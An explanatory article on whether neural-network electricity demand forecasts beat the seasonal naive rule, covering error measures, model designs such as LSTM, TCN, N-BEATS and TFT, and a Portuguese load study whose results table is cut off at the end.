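# Do deep-learning electricity demand forecasts beat a seasonal naive baseline?

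## Electricity demand forecasts, the seasonal naive rule and measures of error

An electricity demand forecast is an estimate of how much electricity a home, building, region or country will use over a coming period. Engineers call this quantity the load and usually state it as the average power over an hour or a quarter-hour, in kilowatts for a home and in megawatts (MW) for a country. A day-ahead forecast gives a value for every hour or quarter-hour of the next day, and the forecaster has to finish it the day before.

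Grids can store only a small part of the electricity they carry, so generation has to match load at every moment and must be planned in advance. In Europe, much of that planning happens through an auction that closes at noon on the day before delivery. According to *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), forecasts of load, price and renewable generation are central inputs to the bids. Transmission grid operators must publish their own load forecasts two hours before the auction closes. Much smaller users also want day-ahead forecasts. In *AI-Powered Predictions for Electricity Load in Prosumer Communities*, Kychkin and Chasparis (2024) forecast the load of three residential buildings in Upper Austria, because a building that can shift some of its consumption to cheaper hours needs to know roughly what the next day's load will be.

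Electricity load is predictable mostly because it repeats. It follows a daily cycle because people sleep at night, get up at similar times and cook in the evening, and a weekly cycle because offices and many factories close at the weekend. Heating, lighting and air conditioning also change with the seasons, but slowly enough that last week's load already reflects most of the seasonal effect.

Temperature and holidays are the main causes of departures from the pattern. A cold snap raises load wherever people heat with electricity, and demand on a Thursday public holiday can resemble a Sunday's. The habits of millions of households average out in national demand, but a single home's demand is less regular, and a forecast that predicts the correct height of its evening peak but places it half an hour late scores badly.

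Many researchers now train neural networks to forecast load. These are models with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer fits to past data. The baseline for comparison is the seasonal naive rule, which predicts that tomorrow's load will equal the load on the same weekday last week. This rule takes almost no computation, so a network is worth using only if it is more accurate.

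A forecast does not always beat a naive baseline. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasting methods, cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on repeating the last value, though those were supply-chain forecasts, not electricity forecasts. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) complain that they regularly find inadequate baselines in papers at leading machine-learning conferences, including prize-winning papers. One example is the use of non-seasonal models as baselines for long forecasts of seasonal data. They regard the seasonal naive forecast as the minimum baseline for data with a clear seasonal pattern.

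### Repeating an earlier day

In forecasting, a "season" is any cycle of fixed length, so a day or a week counts as one. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the most recent value from the same point in the cycle. A set of lecture slides, the University of New Mexico's *The forecasters' toolbox*, gives the general formula:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m(k+1)}, \qquad k = \left\lfloor \frac{h-1}{m} \right\rfloor$$

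Here $T$ is the last period with a known load, $h$ is the number of periods ahead, $m$ is the length of the season in periods, and the brackets mean rounding down. For hourly data, $m = 168$ for the weekly seasonal naive forecast and $m = 24$ for the daily one. For quarter-hourly data, $m$ is 672 and 96 respectively. Some papers call either rule "persistence", which elsewhere means repeating the last value, so it is worth checking which lag a paper uses.

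When the horizon is no longer than one season, $k$ is zero and the forecast is $y_{T+h-m}$, the value one week or one day before the target. For longer horizons, that value has not happened yet, so $k$ adds enough whole seasons to reach one that has. Under the weekly rule, a forecast for ten days ahead uses the value two weeks before the target.

This problem affects the daily rule in ordinary day-ahead forecasting. Suppose it is 11:00 on Monday and the latest known value is the load for the hour that began at 10:00. For 08:00 on Tuesday, $h$ is 22 and the formula uses the load at 08:00 on Monday. For 20:00 on Tuesday, $h$ is 34, so $k$ is 1 and the formula uses the load at 20:00 on Sunday. The forecast for Tuesday therefore combines Monday's morning with Sunday's evening, which makes it rather poor. A study that lets the daily rule use all of Monday's load has in effect moved the deadline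 to midnight. The weekly rule gives the same forecast with either deadline.

The weekly seasonal naive rule handles unusual days badly, because each isolated disturbance produces two errors. If a holiday lowers a Thursday's load by 800 MW, the forecast is 800 MW too high that day and 800 MW too low a week later, when the rule repeats the holiday's load.

The daily and weekly naive rules can be combined. Lago and colleagues, in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), list a mixed rule that repeats the previous day for Tuesday to Friday and the same day of the previous week for Saturday, Sunday and Monday. They wrote about prices, but the same reasoning applies to load, because Tuesday's demand resembles Monday's, whereas Monday's does not resemble Sunday's. They still prefer the weekly rule as a benchmark because it is easier to compute than the mixed rule and, unlike the daily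 rule, captures the weekly cycle.

Another patch is to average. The forecast for next Monday at 08:00 becomes the mean of the last $N$ Mondays at 08:00:

$$\hat{y}_d(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{d-7i}(t)$$

where $y_d(t)$ is the load at time $t$ on day $d$. With $N = 1$ this is the weekly seasonal naive forecast again. It needs no training, no weather data and no software beyond a spreadsheet, and it turns out to be a much harder baseline than its simplicity suggests.

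### Measures of error

Write $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ for the error in period $t$ and let the test set have $n$ periods. Three measures summarise those errors directly:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2}, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in the units of the load, but the RMSE gives more weight to large errors. A forecast that is wrong by 100 MW in each of four hours has an MAE and an RMSE of 100 MW. A forecast that is perfect for three hours and wrong by 400 MW in the other has the same MAE but an RMSE of 200 MW. Which measure is right depends on what an error costs. In most electricity trading, as Lago and colleagues point out, the cost grows in proportion to the error, which is a reason to prefer the MAE.

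Forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimises expected absolute error, while forecasting their mean minimises expected squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that give a new network an advantage, perhaps unintentionally, by training it to minimise absolute error, comparing it with models that all minimise squared error, and reporting the MAE.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) has no units, so it looks comparable across countries and homes. It works tolerably for national load, which never comes near zero, but not for a home that uses almost nothing at night, where dividing a trivial error by a tiny load gives an enormous percentage. At a load of exactly zero, the MAPE is infinite or undefined. This is one of the defects that led Hyndman and Koehler to look for alternatives in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). Even when loads stay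 well above zero, the MAPE does not show whether the task was hard. A MAPE of 2 percent may be excellent for one grid and worse than repeating last week's load for another.

What these comparisons need is a ratio. The relative error divides the model's error by the naive forecast's error over exactly the same test periods:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sum |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sum |y_t - \hat{y}^{\,\text{naive}}_t|}$$

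Dividing the model's MAE by the MAE from repeating last week's demand gives a ratio that is below 1 when the model is more accurate and above 1 when it is less accurate. The ratio can also be calculated with RMSE instead of MAE.

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The load at 08:00 on a Monday is 5,000 MW. At 08:00 it was 5,250 MW a week earlier and 4,100 MW the day before. A model forecasts 5,100 MW.

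| Forecast | Value (MW) | Absolute error (MW) | Percentage error | Model's error divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5,100 | 100 | 2% | |
| Weekly seasonal naive | 5,250 | 250 | 5% | 0.40 |
| Daily seasonal naive | 4,100 | 900 | 18% | 0.11 |

The same model cuts the error by 60 percent relative to the weekly rule and by 89 percent relative to the daily one. A worse model with a forecast of 5,300 MW would have a relative error of 1.20 against the weekly rule and 0.33 against the daily one, so it would lose to the first and easily beat the second. Researchers can therefore make a model look better by choosing the daily rule and a test set with many Mondays.

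The choice of naive rule affects the ranking of models less than the size of their measured gain over the baseline. On a single series of load data, changing the rule changes the number that divides each model's error, but that number is the same for every model, so the best model stays the best, as Lago and colleagues note. The ranking can change when these ratios are averaged over many homes or countries, because the weight of each series then depends on the baseline's error on it.

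The single-hour ratio in the example is only an illustration. If the weekly rule happens to be off by only 2 MW at 09:00 and the model by 50 MW, the ratio for that hour is 25. Averaging it with the example's ratio of 0.4 gives 12.7, which makes a decent model look very poor. Summing each method's errors before dividing gives 150 / 252, or 0.60.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed, is also a ratio, and it is easy to confuse with the relative error. It divides the model's MAE on the test data by the MAE of a naive forecast on the training data, that is, on the past:

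$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum |e_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

If both ratios use the same naive rule, MASE equals the relative error multiplied by the naive rule's test error over its training error. Those two errors are seldom equal. The University of New Mexico's *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from the same lecture series, gives an example using Australian beer production. Repeating the same quarter of an earlier year gives an MAE of 14.3 megalitres on the training data and 13.4 on the ten quarters after it, so the seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 0.94 on the test data. A network with a MASE of 0.94 on those quarters would only match the seasonal naive forecast, even though its score appears to show a 6 percent improvement.

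The choice of $m$ can also make MASE misleading. The original form sets $m = 1$, so the denominator is the average absolute change in load from one hour to the next. Predicting the next hour is much easier than forecasting the whole of the next day, so a good day-ahead forecast can easily have a MASE above 1.

Lago and colleagues also object that two models with training periods of different lengths get different denominators, and that an ensemble of such models has no single training period to divide by. Hyndman and Koehler used the training period because a single forecast per series gives too few test errors to form a stable ratio. Load data rarely has that problem, since a year of hourly data contains 8,760 values. The relative error is therefore the better measure of whether a network beats the naive rule.

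### What averaging alone can gain

A relative error of 0.75 against the weekly rule does not imply that a network has learned something subtle about weather or human habits, as a short calculation shows.

Take the load at 08:00 on Mondays and write it as

$$y_w = \mu + \varepsilon_w$$

where $w$ counts the weeks, $\mu$ is the normal load for that hour of the week, and $\varepsilon_w$ is a random deviation with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Assume that the normal weekly profile does not change and that the deviations are independent from one week to the next. The weekly rule forecasts $y_{w-1}$, so its error is

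$$y_w - y_{w-1} = \varepsilon_w - \varepsilon_{w-1}$$

If the deviations are independent, their variances add, so the error of the seasonal naive rule has variance $2s^2$. Half of this comes from the target day and half from the day that the rule repeats. A forecast equal to the profile $\mu$ has only the error $\varepsilon_w$, with variance $s^2$. The ratio of the two RMSEs is $\sqrt{s^2/2s^2} = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, so a forecast that uses only the normal profile for a Monday has an RMSE 29 percent lower than that of the seasonal naive rule.

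Nobody has the exact profile, but a few past weeks come close. The mean of $N$ past weeks has an error variance of $s^2(1 + 1/N)$:

| Forecast | Error variance | RMSE relative to the weekly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last week | $2s^2$ | 1.00 |
| Mean of 2 past weeks | $1.5s^2$ | 0.87 |
| Mean of 4 past weeks | $1.25s^2$ | 0.79 |
| Mean of 8 past weeks | $1.125s^2$ | 0.75 |
| The exact profile | $s^2$ | 0.71 |

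Averaging four Mondays in a spreadsheet already achieves 21 percentage points of the 29 percent gain. A network that beats the weekly rule by 20 to 30 percent may therefore have learned only to average. The gain is still real and useful to a grid operator, but the operator could have had most of it without a network.

Real load does not satisfy these assumptions exactly. Correlation between deviations within a day, however strong, does not change the RMSE ratios (a hot Monday is hot all afternoon), but correlation across weeks does. Cold spells can outlast a week and school holidays run for several, so this week's deviation often resembles last week's. If the correlation between deviations one week apart is $\rho$, the weekly rule's error variance falls to $2s^2(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the rule is as accurate as the exact long-run profile, and above that it is more accurate.

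In the extreme case, each week's load equals last week's plus fresh noise, a process called a seasonal random walk. No forecast from past load can then beat the seasonal naive one, as *Low-hanging fruit* notes, and the mean of four weeks has an RMSE 37 percent larger. The four-week mean has some of the same disadvantage when load is climbing into winter, because it is on average two and a half weeks out of date.

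If the noise follows a normal distribution, the ratios in the table hold for both RMSE and MAE. If it consists mostly of rare, large shocks such as holidays, the MAE of the exact profile can fall towards half that of the weekly rule, because each shock causes two errors under the rule and one under the profile. A four-week mean does not achieve that gain. After the holiday that took 800 MW off a Thursday, the mean is 200 MW too low on each of the next four Thursdays. Together with the 800 MW error on the holiday itself, its absolute errors add up to 1,600 MW, the same as for the weekly rule. Taking the median of the last four Thursdays instead leaves only the 800 MW error on the holiday.

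The calculation also gives a rough idea of when a model has done more than average past weeks. Averaging alone could produce an RMSE ratio of 0.5 only if the deviations tended to reverse from week to week, which would be odd for load. Otherwise, the model must have predicted part of the deviation itself, perhaps from a temperature forecast, a holiday calendar, or just the fact that the previous day's load was already high.

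A simple average can be hard to beat when forecasting the load of residential buildings. *Hourly Short Term Load Forecasting for Residential Buildings and Energy Communities* (Kychkin and Chasparis, 2025) tested models on the combined load of the three Austrian buildings through 2016, with every model retrained daily on the data up to then. One model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network designed for sequences, which took the quarter-hourly load of the previous ten days as input. Another model was the plain mean of those same ten days, including weekends.

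Over the year, the ten-day mean had an RMSE of 0.621 times the average load, compared with 0.653 for the LSTM and 0.731 for the mean of past same weekdays. In these buildings, recent days were therefore a better guide than matching weekdays. The LSTM did better than the ten-day mean in January and February but worse in the other four months that the paper lists separately. Over the year, its error was 11 percent lower than that of the same-weekday mean but 5 percent higher than that of the ten-day mean, so whether it beats the baseline depends on which average is used. Three buildings and one network design show little about LSTMs in general.

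## How the neural forecasting models work

Five network designs recur in comparisons with the weekly rule, including the LSTM that lost to a ten-day mean in Austria. Each takes a look-back window of past hourly loads, $x_1, \dots, x_L$, with the most recent hour last, and returns a forecast for each of the next day's 24 hours. The designs differ in how they compute the forecasts from the past loads. To keep the indices simple, we assume that the forecaster works at midnight and has all of the previous day's load.

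### A single linear layer

The five designs are easiest to understand from a sixth, which is hardly a network at all. A linear layer computes each forecast as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

$$\hat{y}_h = b_h + \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{h,j}\,x_j, \qquad h = 1, \dots, 24$$

With $L = 168$ the window is exactly one week long, so $x_1$ is the load one week before the first hour of tomorrow, the value that the weekly rule uses as its forecast for that hour. If $w_{h,h} = 1$ for every hour $h$ and all other weights and constants are zero, the layer returns $\hat{y}_h = x_h$, which is the weekly seasonal naive forecast. In a longer window, the weight of 1 for hour $h$ moves to position $j = L - 168 + h$. A window shorter than 145 hours contains none of the 24 values that the rule repeats, and a window must be at least 168 hours long to contain all of them.

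*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that a linear layer with weights of this kind predicts a series without error if the series repeats exactly, with a period no longer than the window. When the window holds several periods, many sets of weights achieve this, because the layer can copy the value from any one of those periods or combine the copies using coefficients that add up to 1. Real load does not repeat exactly, so different combinations give different forecasts. For example, weights of one quarter on the same hour in each of the last four weeks make a 672-hour linear layer compute the four-week mean. The layer can therefore reproduce both the spreadsheet averages and the weekly rule, and fitting it to data selects among these and the combinations between them.

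Linear forecasters are easy to fit because an explicit formula gives the weights that minimize squared error. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) reports that this formula gave better forecasts than step-by-step training in 72 percent of its test settings. It also shows that several published linear forecasters, including the popular DLinear, are equivalent to ordinary linear regression, or nearly so. Some variants subtract the window's mean or last value before forecasting and add it back afterwards, which forces the weights for each forecast hour to sum to 1. The weights that copy a past value, as the seasonal naive baseline does, also sum to 1.

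This makes a defeat by the weekly rule informative. On the training data, the best-fitting linear layer cannot have a larger mean squared error than the rule, because the rule is one of the candidates. If the layer then loses on new data, something went wrong other than a lack of capacity:

- It may have failed to *estimate*: training stopped before it reached good weights.
- It may have failed to *generalise*. Each forecast hour has 168 weights and a constant to fit, and with a few months of data many of them will fit noise.
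- It may have failed to *adapt*. After a lockdown or a factory closure the weekly rule repeats the new pattern within seven days, whereas fitted weights still reflect the old one.

There is one loophole. A layer trained on squared error but scored on absolute error could lose even on its own training data.

### The multi-layer perceptron

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts further layers between the inputs and the 24 outputs. Each unit in these hidden layers takes a weighted sum and then applies a simple non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. With two hidden layers,

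$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad \hat{y} = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

Without the ReLU, the three steps would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The ReLU lets a unit stay at zero until, say, the previous evening's load exceeds 6,000 MW, and then grow with the excess. The forecast can then respond to a cold snap without responding to ordinary fluctuations in mild weather.

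The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so an MLP with at least 24 units in each hidden layer can carry 24 loads through to the output and copy the weekly rule exactly. (If rescaling has made some loads negative, adding a constant first makes them positive.) An MLP built on the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ can only approximate the rule, because that function is curved almost everywhere. *A Comparative Assessment of Deep Learning Models for Day-Ahead Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Seisopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which compares all five designs on Portuguese demand, prints the logistic formula under the name ReLU, which obscures this difference.

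An MLP's architecture does not encode the time order of its inputs, so shuffling the 168 inputs in the same way for every day would not affect how well the network trains.

### The long short-term memory network

A recurrent network reads the window one hour at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. In early versions the training signal faded as it passed back through many time steps, so the networks struggled to connect an output with an input from long before. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the LSTM to solve this problem. Its main part is a memory cell $c_t$, whose contents can pass from one step to the next almost unchanged. In the standard version that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe, leaving out some optional connections, each step computes

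$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication and $h_t$ is the output of the step. The new candidate value $z_t$ depends on the current load and the previous output. The three other quantities are gates, which get their name, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, because each one multiplies another value. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell shows in the output. The 1997 design had no forget gate. Later researchers added it so that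 the network could clear its own memory.

Small differences in the forget gate's value matter over a week. If the gate stays at 0.99, 18 percent of a stored value is left after 168 hours, compared with 85 percent at 0.999.

After processing the last hour of the window, the network has a state of fixed size, perhaps a few dozen numbers per layer. A second part, the decoder, turns this state into 24 hourly forecasts. The decoder can be another LSTM that produces the forecasts one hour at a time, or a linear layer that produces them all at once.

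An LSTM can only approximate the weekly rule, since its gates never reach exactly 0 or 1 and the tanh function distorts the values passing through it. The approximation could in principle be very close, but training may not find it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) gave small networks ten random digits, followed by a long run of zeros, and had them reproduce the digits at the end. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20 percent before the gap reached 50 steps, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight possible digits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had reported success over gaps of more than 1,000 steps, but on different artificial tasks. Load is also easier to remember than random digits, because yesterday's profile already contains much of last week's. Still, LSTMs are generally bad at tasks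 like holding 24 separate values for six days.

### The temporal convolutional network

In the copying test of Bai and colleagues, the temporal convolutional network (TCN) reached 100 percent accuracy at every length. Instead of carrying a state forward, it looks up past values at fixed distances. Its basic operation, the dilated causal convolution, is a weighted sum of $k$ inputs spaced $d$ hours apart:

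$$F(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)\,x_{s - d\cdot i}$$

Here $k$ is the kernel size and $d$ is the dilation. The convolution applies the same $k$ weights at every position in the sequence. It is "causal" because the output at hour $s$ uses only hour $s$ and earlier hours.

One such layer extends the reach into the past by $(k-1)d$ hours. Bai and colleagues group the layers into blocks of two with the same dilation, and increase the dilation by a constant factor $b$, the dilation base, from each block to the next. Adding up the contributions gives the receptive field, the stretch of input that can affect one output, after $n$ blocks:

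$$R = 1 + 2(k-1)\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} b^j = 1 + 2(k-1)\,\frac{b^n - 1}{b - 1}$$

For a kernel of 4 and a dilation base of 8, the values that tuning selected in Portugal, this works out as follows.

| Blocks | Convolution layers | Dilation of the newest block | Hours it adds | Receptive field (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 55 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 384 | 439 |

Two blocks cover far less than a week's 168 hours, so the network needs three blocks, or six layers. Pelekis and colleagues give the formula $R = b^l(k-1)$ for $l$ layers, which yields 192 hours for two layers and wrongly implies that two are enough. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting*, the companion paper by Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues (2023), has a correct formula for networks with one convolution per layer.

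Only $7 \times 7 \times 7 = 343$ of the 439 hours can affect a given output. The first block reaches back 0 to 6 hours and the second moves in steps of eight, so the network skips some hours, such as those exactly 7, 15 and 23 hours back. A dilation base of 7 or less would close these gaps.

A TCN's output is as long as its input. To get a day-ahead forecast, a researcher can train the output at each hour to match the load 24 hours later, so that the last 24 outputs forecast tomorrow's load. The weekly rule needs the input 144 hours before each of those outputs. Since $144 = 2 \times 64 + 2 \times 8$, that hour is not in a gap, and a three-block TCN with ReLUs can copy the rule exactly. However, the forecast for the first hour of tomorrow comes from the output 23 hours before the end of the window, and because a TCN is causal, that output can't use the last 23 hours of input.

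### N-BEATS

In *N-BEATS*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) went back to plain MLP layers and changed how they are connected. N-BEATS (neural basis expansion analysis) is a chain of blocks. Each block forecasts the next 24 hours and also produces a "backcast", an estimate of part of its own input.

Inside block $\ell$, the input $x_\ell$ goes through four ReLU layers. Two linear layers then turn the result into two short lists of coefficients, $\theta^f_\ell$ for the forecast and $\theta^b_\ell$ for the backcast, and two more expand these lists to full length:

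$$\hat{y}_\ell = V^f_\ell\,\theta^f_\ell + b^f_\ell, \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = V^b_\ell\,\theta^b_\ell + b^b_\ell$$

Each column of $V^f_\ell$ is a 24-hour curve that the block has learned, and the coefficients say how much of each curve to add. The next block receives what is left of the input after subtracting the backcast, and the final forecast is the sum over all blocks:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_\ell \hat{y}_\ell$$

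Suppose the load at 08:00 last Monday was 5,250 MW. The first block's backcast for that hour is 5,000 MW, so the second block receives the remaining 250 MW. The first block forecasts 5,000 MW for 08:00 tomorrow. The second block uses the remainders from the whole week to add 120 MW, which brings the total so far to 5,120 MW. A backcast is meant to remove whatever would not help the later blocks, so it need not reproduce the input faithfully.

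The subtraction improves accuracy modestly. Oreshkin and colleagues tested it on the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, which are mostly business and economic data. An ensemble of 18 networks scored 0.803 with the subtraction and 0.822 when every block received the full input instead. Lower scores are better, and a seasonally adjusted naive forecast scores 1.

N-BEATS can also copy the weekly rule exactly if it has enough coefficients. The Portuguese networks had five per block, so a single block could only mix five curves, too few to reproduce 24 unrelated values. Five blocks could reproduce them if their backcasts were zero and each block handled up to five of the 24 hours. The tuned network had 18 blocks, more than the five needed.

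### The temporal fusion transformer

The other four designs can work from past load alone. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced the temporal fusion transformer (TFT) for forecasters who have many kinds of input. The TFT accepts fixed facts about a series, covariates known only up to the present (such as measured temperature), and covariates known in advance (such as tomorrow's weekday or a holiday marker).

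The network starts with **variable selection**. It turns every input variable into a vector of the same length and computes one weight per variable for each hour. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the network passes the weighted sum of the vectors to the next stage. If temperature helps predict demand in January but not in May, its weight can be higher in January.

A **recurrent layer** of two LSTMs follows. The first processes the look-back window and passes its final state to the second, which steps through the 24 hours to be forecast using the covariates known in advance. The layer outputs a vector for each past and future hour that reflects nearby hours.

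**Attention** then gives each future hour direct access to distant ones. For every hour the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, and collects them as the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ measures how well one hour's key matches one query, and the softmax function turns each query's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for each future hour is the weighted average of the value vectors. Attention can use information from 168 hours back as directly as information from one hour back, whereas an LSTM has to preserve it through every step in between.

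A TFT can only approximate the weekly rule, partly because of its softmax. If the same hour last week scores 4 and the other 167 hours score 0, that hour gets a weight of 0.25. At a score of 10 the weight is 0.99, and it never reaches 1. The TFT's LSTMs and the layers that rescale the vectors add further distortion.

The **outputs** are quantiles, usually the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the possible load in each hour. For quantile $q$ the training error is

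$$QL(y, \hat{y}, q) = q\,(y - \hat{y})_+ + (1-q)\,(\hat{y} - y)_+$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. At $q = 0.9$, a forecast 100 MW too low costs 90 and one 100 MW too high costs 10, which pushes the output up to a level that load exceeds only a tenth of the time. At $q = 0.5$ the formula is half the absolute error, so the middle output is a forecast of the median.

Not all of these components help forecast load. On the hourly consumption of 370 electricity customers, Lim and colleagues found that the median forecast improved when they removed the recurrent layer, and that the hour of the day got a larger selection weight than past consumption. They suggest that the daily cycle dominates everything else in those data. In their main comparison, Pelekis and colleagues gave the TFT only past load and trained it on squared error. Variable selection then had almost nothing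 to select from, so the comparison provides little evidence of how a TFT would perform with a holiday calendar and a weather forecast.

### Training and ensembles

Apart from the linear layer, none of these models has a formula for its best weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. The computer makes forecasts for a batch of past windows, calculates the average error $E$, works out how $E$ would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

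$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\alpha$ is called the learning rate. Researchers usually start training windows at every hour, not just at midnight. The seven years of Portuguese training data contain 2,556 days but about 61,000 such windows, although neighbouring windows share nearly all their values. With hourly starts, output 8 is the forecast for eight hours after the window ends, whatever the time of day, and a network without clock covariates has to infer the time from the shape of the load.

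The error $E$ is usually the mean squared or mean absolute error. Unusual days influence the weights far more under squared error, where a holiday error of 800 MW counts as much as 64 ordinary errors of 100 MW, compared with eight under absolute error.

If training goes on for too long, the network starts to fit random noise in the training data. To prevent this, researchers use early stopping. They set aside a validation period, check the error on it after each pass through the training data, and stop training when that error no longer falls. Pelekis and colleagues stopped after ten passes without improvement, and Greff and colleagues stopped after fifteen in experiments on speech, handwriting and music. Early stopping can put a network at a disadvantage against the weekly rule, because the network starts with random weights that produce forecasts far from the rule's, and training may end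 before it learns the rule. One remedy is to have the network forecast the change from last week's load. An output of zero then gives the same forecast as the weekly rule, and training only has to improve on it.

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different networks. This hardly matters for a linear layer trained on squared error, because every sufficiently long run approaches the same lowest error. A deeper network's error has many low points, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. A single network's score therefore depends partly on chance, and training several networks and combining their forecasts is a simple way to improve accuracy.

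Averaging helps because the networks' individual errors partly cancel. For $M$ forecasts $\hat{y}_m$ with mean $\bar{y}$,

$$(\bar{y} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat{y}_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat{y}_m - \bar{y})^2$$

When several networks' forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the mean forecast equals the networks' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean). If the load is 5,000 MW and two networks forecast 5,100 and 5,300 MW, their squared errors average 50,000 and the spread is 10,000, so the mean forecast of 5,200 MW has a squared error of 40,000. The mean forecast's squared error can therefore never exceed the networks' average, and the improvement is largest when their forecasts differ most. Many studies use the median instead, which lacks this guarantee but is little affected by a single very inaccurate network.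 In Portugal, the median of 30 networks beat the average single network for all five designs.

Oreshkin and colleagues deliberately built an ensemble of networks that would disagree. The full ensemble had 180 networks, which differed in the error measure they were trained on, the length of their look-back window (two to seven times the forecast horizon) and their random start. They found that standard regularization methods, which constrain a network during training, improved the individual networks but made the ensemble worse. If the same design were used to forecast load 24 hours ahead, only the networks with the longest window, 168 hours, would receive all of the data from the same day last week.

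The gain from averaging more networks levels off quickly. Suppose that half of the variance of each network's error is shared by all the networks and the other half is independent. Averaging ten networks then gives an RMSE 26 percent lower than that of a single network, averaging 30 gives one 28 percent lower, and no number of networks can lower it by more than 29 percent. Oreshkin and colleagues lost less than 0.5 percent in accuracy when they cut their ensemble from 180 networks to 18. Averaging can't remove the shared error. For example, if none of the networks has a temperature forecast among its inputs, they will all miss the same cold snap.

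## National demand in Portugal: five neural networks against a repeated week

In 2023 Pelekis and colleagues tested all five neural network designs on Portugal's hourly national load and compared them with the daily and weekly seasonal naive rules. The study is now dated because its networks were trained only on Portuguese load and it includes no foundation model. It remains useful because every method forecast the same days and was scored in the same way.

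Pelekis and colleagues trained the networks on data from 2013 to 2019, chose their settings on 2020 and tested them on 2021. In the main comparison, the networks received only past load. They made 365 forecasts, one per day, each starting at midnight with all of the previous day's load known. A bidder in the European auction would lack about half of that day's load data, so the midnight start helps the daily rule and probably the networks too. The weights stayed fixed throughout 2021 while the look-back window moved forward, so a forecast for December 2021 combined recent load with weights fitted to pre-pandemic data.

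Pelekis and colleagues tuned each design over 100 trials, using a search program that picked new settings based on earlier results. Look-back windows could be as short as 24 hours, but the program selected 168 hours for the TFT, 192 for the MLP and N-BEATS, 240 for the LSTM and 456 for the TCN, so every window contained the full day that the weekly rule repeats. The researchers then trained 30 networks per design with the selected settings and different random starts, and used the median of the 30 forecasts as the ensemble forecast.

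| Method | MAPE, single (%) | MAPE, ensemble (%) | RMSE, single (MW) | RMSE, ensemble (MW) | Tuning and training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rule | 6.52 | – | 552 | – | 1 |
| Weekly rule | 4.29 | – | 402 | – | 1 |
| N-BEATS | 2.43 | 1.90 | 214 | 182 | 2,983 |
| MLP | 2.44 | 2.02 | 212 | 187 | 262 |
| TFT | 3.36 | 2.17 | 301 | 208 | 6,653 |
| TCN | 2.52 | 2.22 | 226 | 205 | 5,349 |
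| LSTM | 2.63 | 2.23 | 259 | 213 | 2,343 |

The figures for single networks are averages over the 30. Dividing each MAPE by that of a naive rule gives the relative errors:

| Design | Single, against weekly rule | Ensemble, against weekly rule | Single, against daily rule | Ensemble, against daily rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| MLP | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
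| TFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| TCN | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
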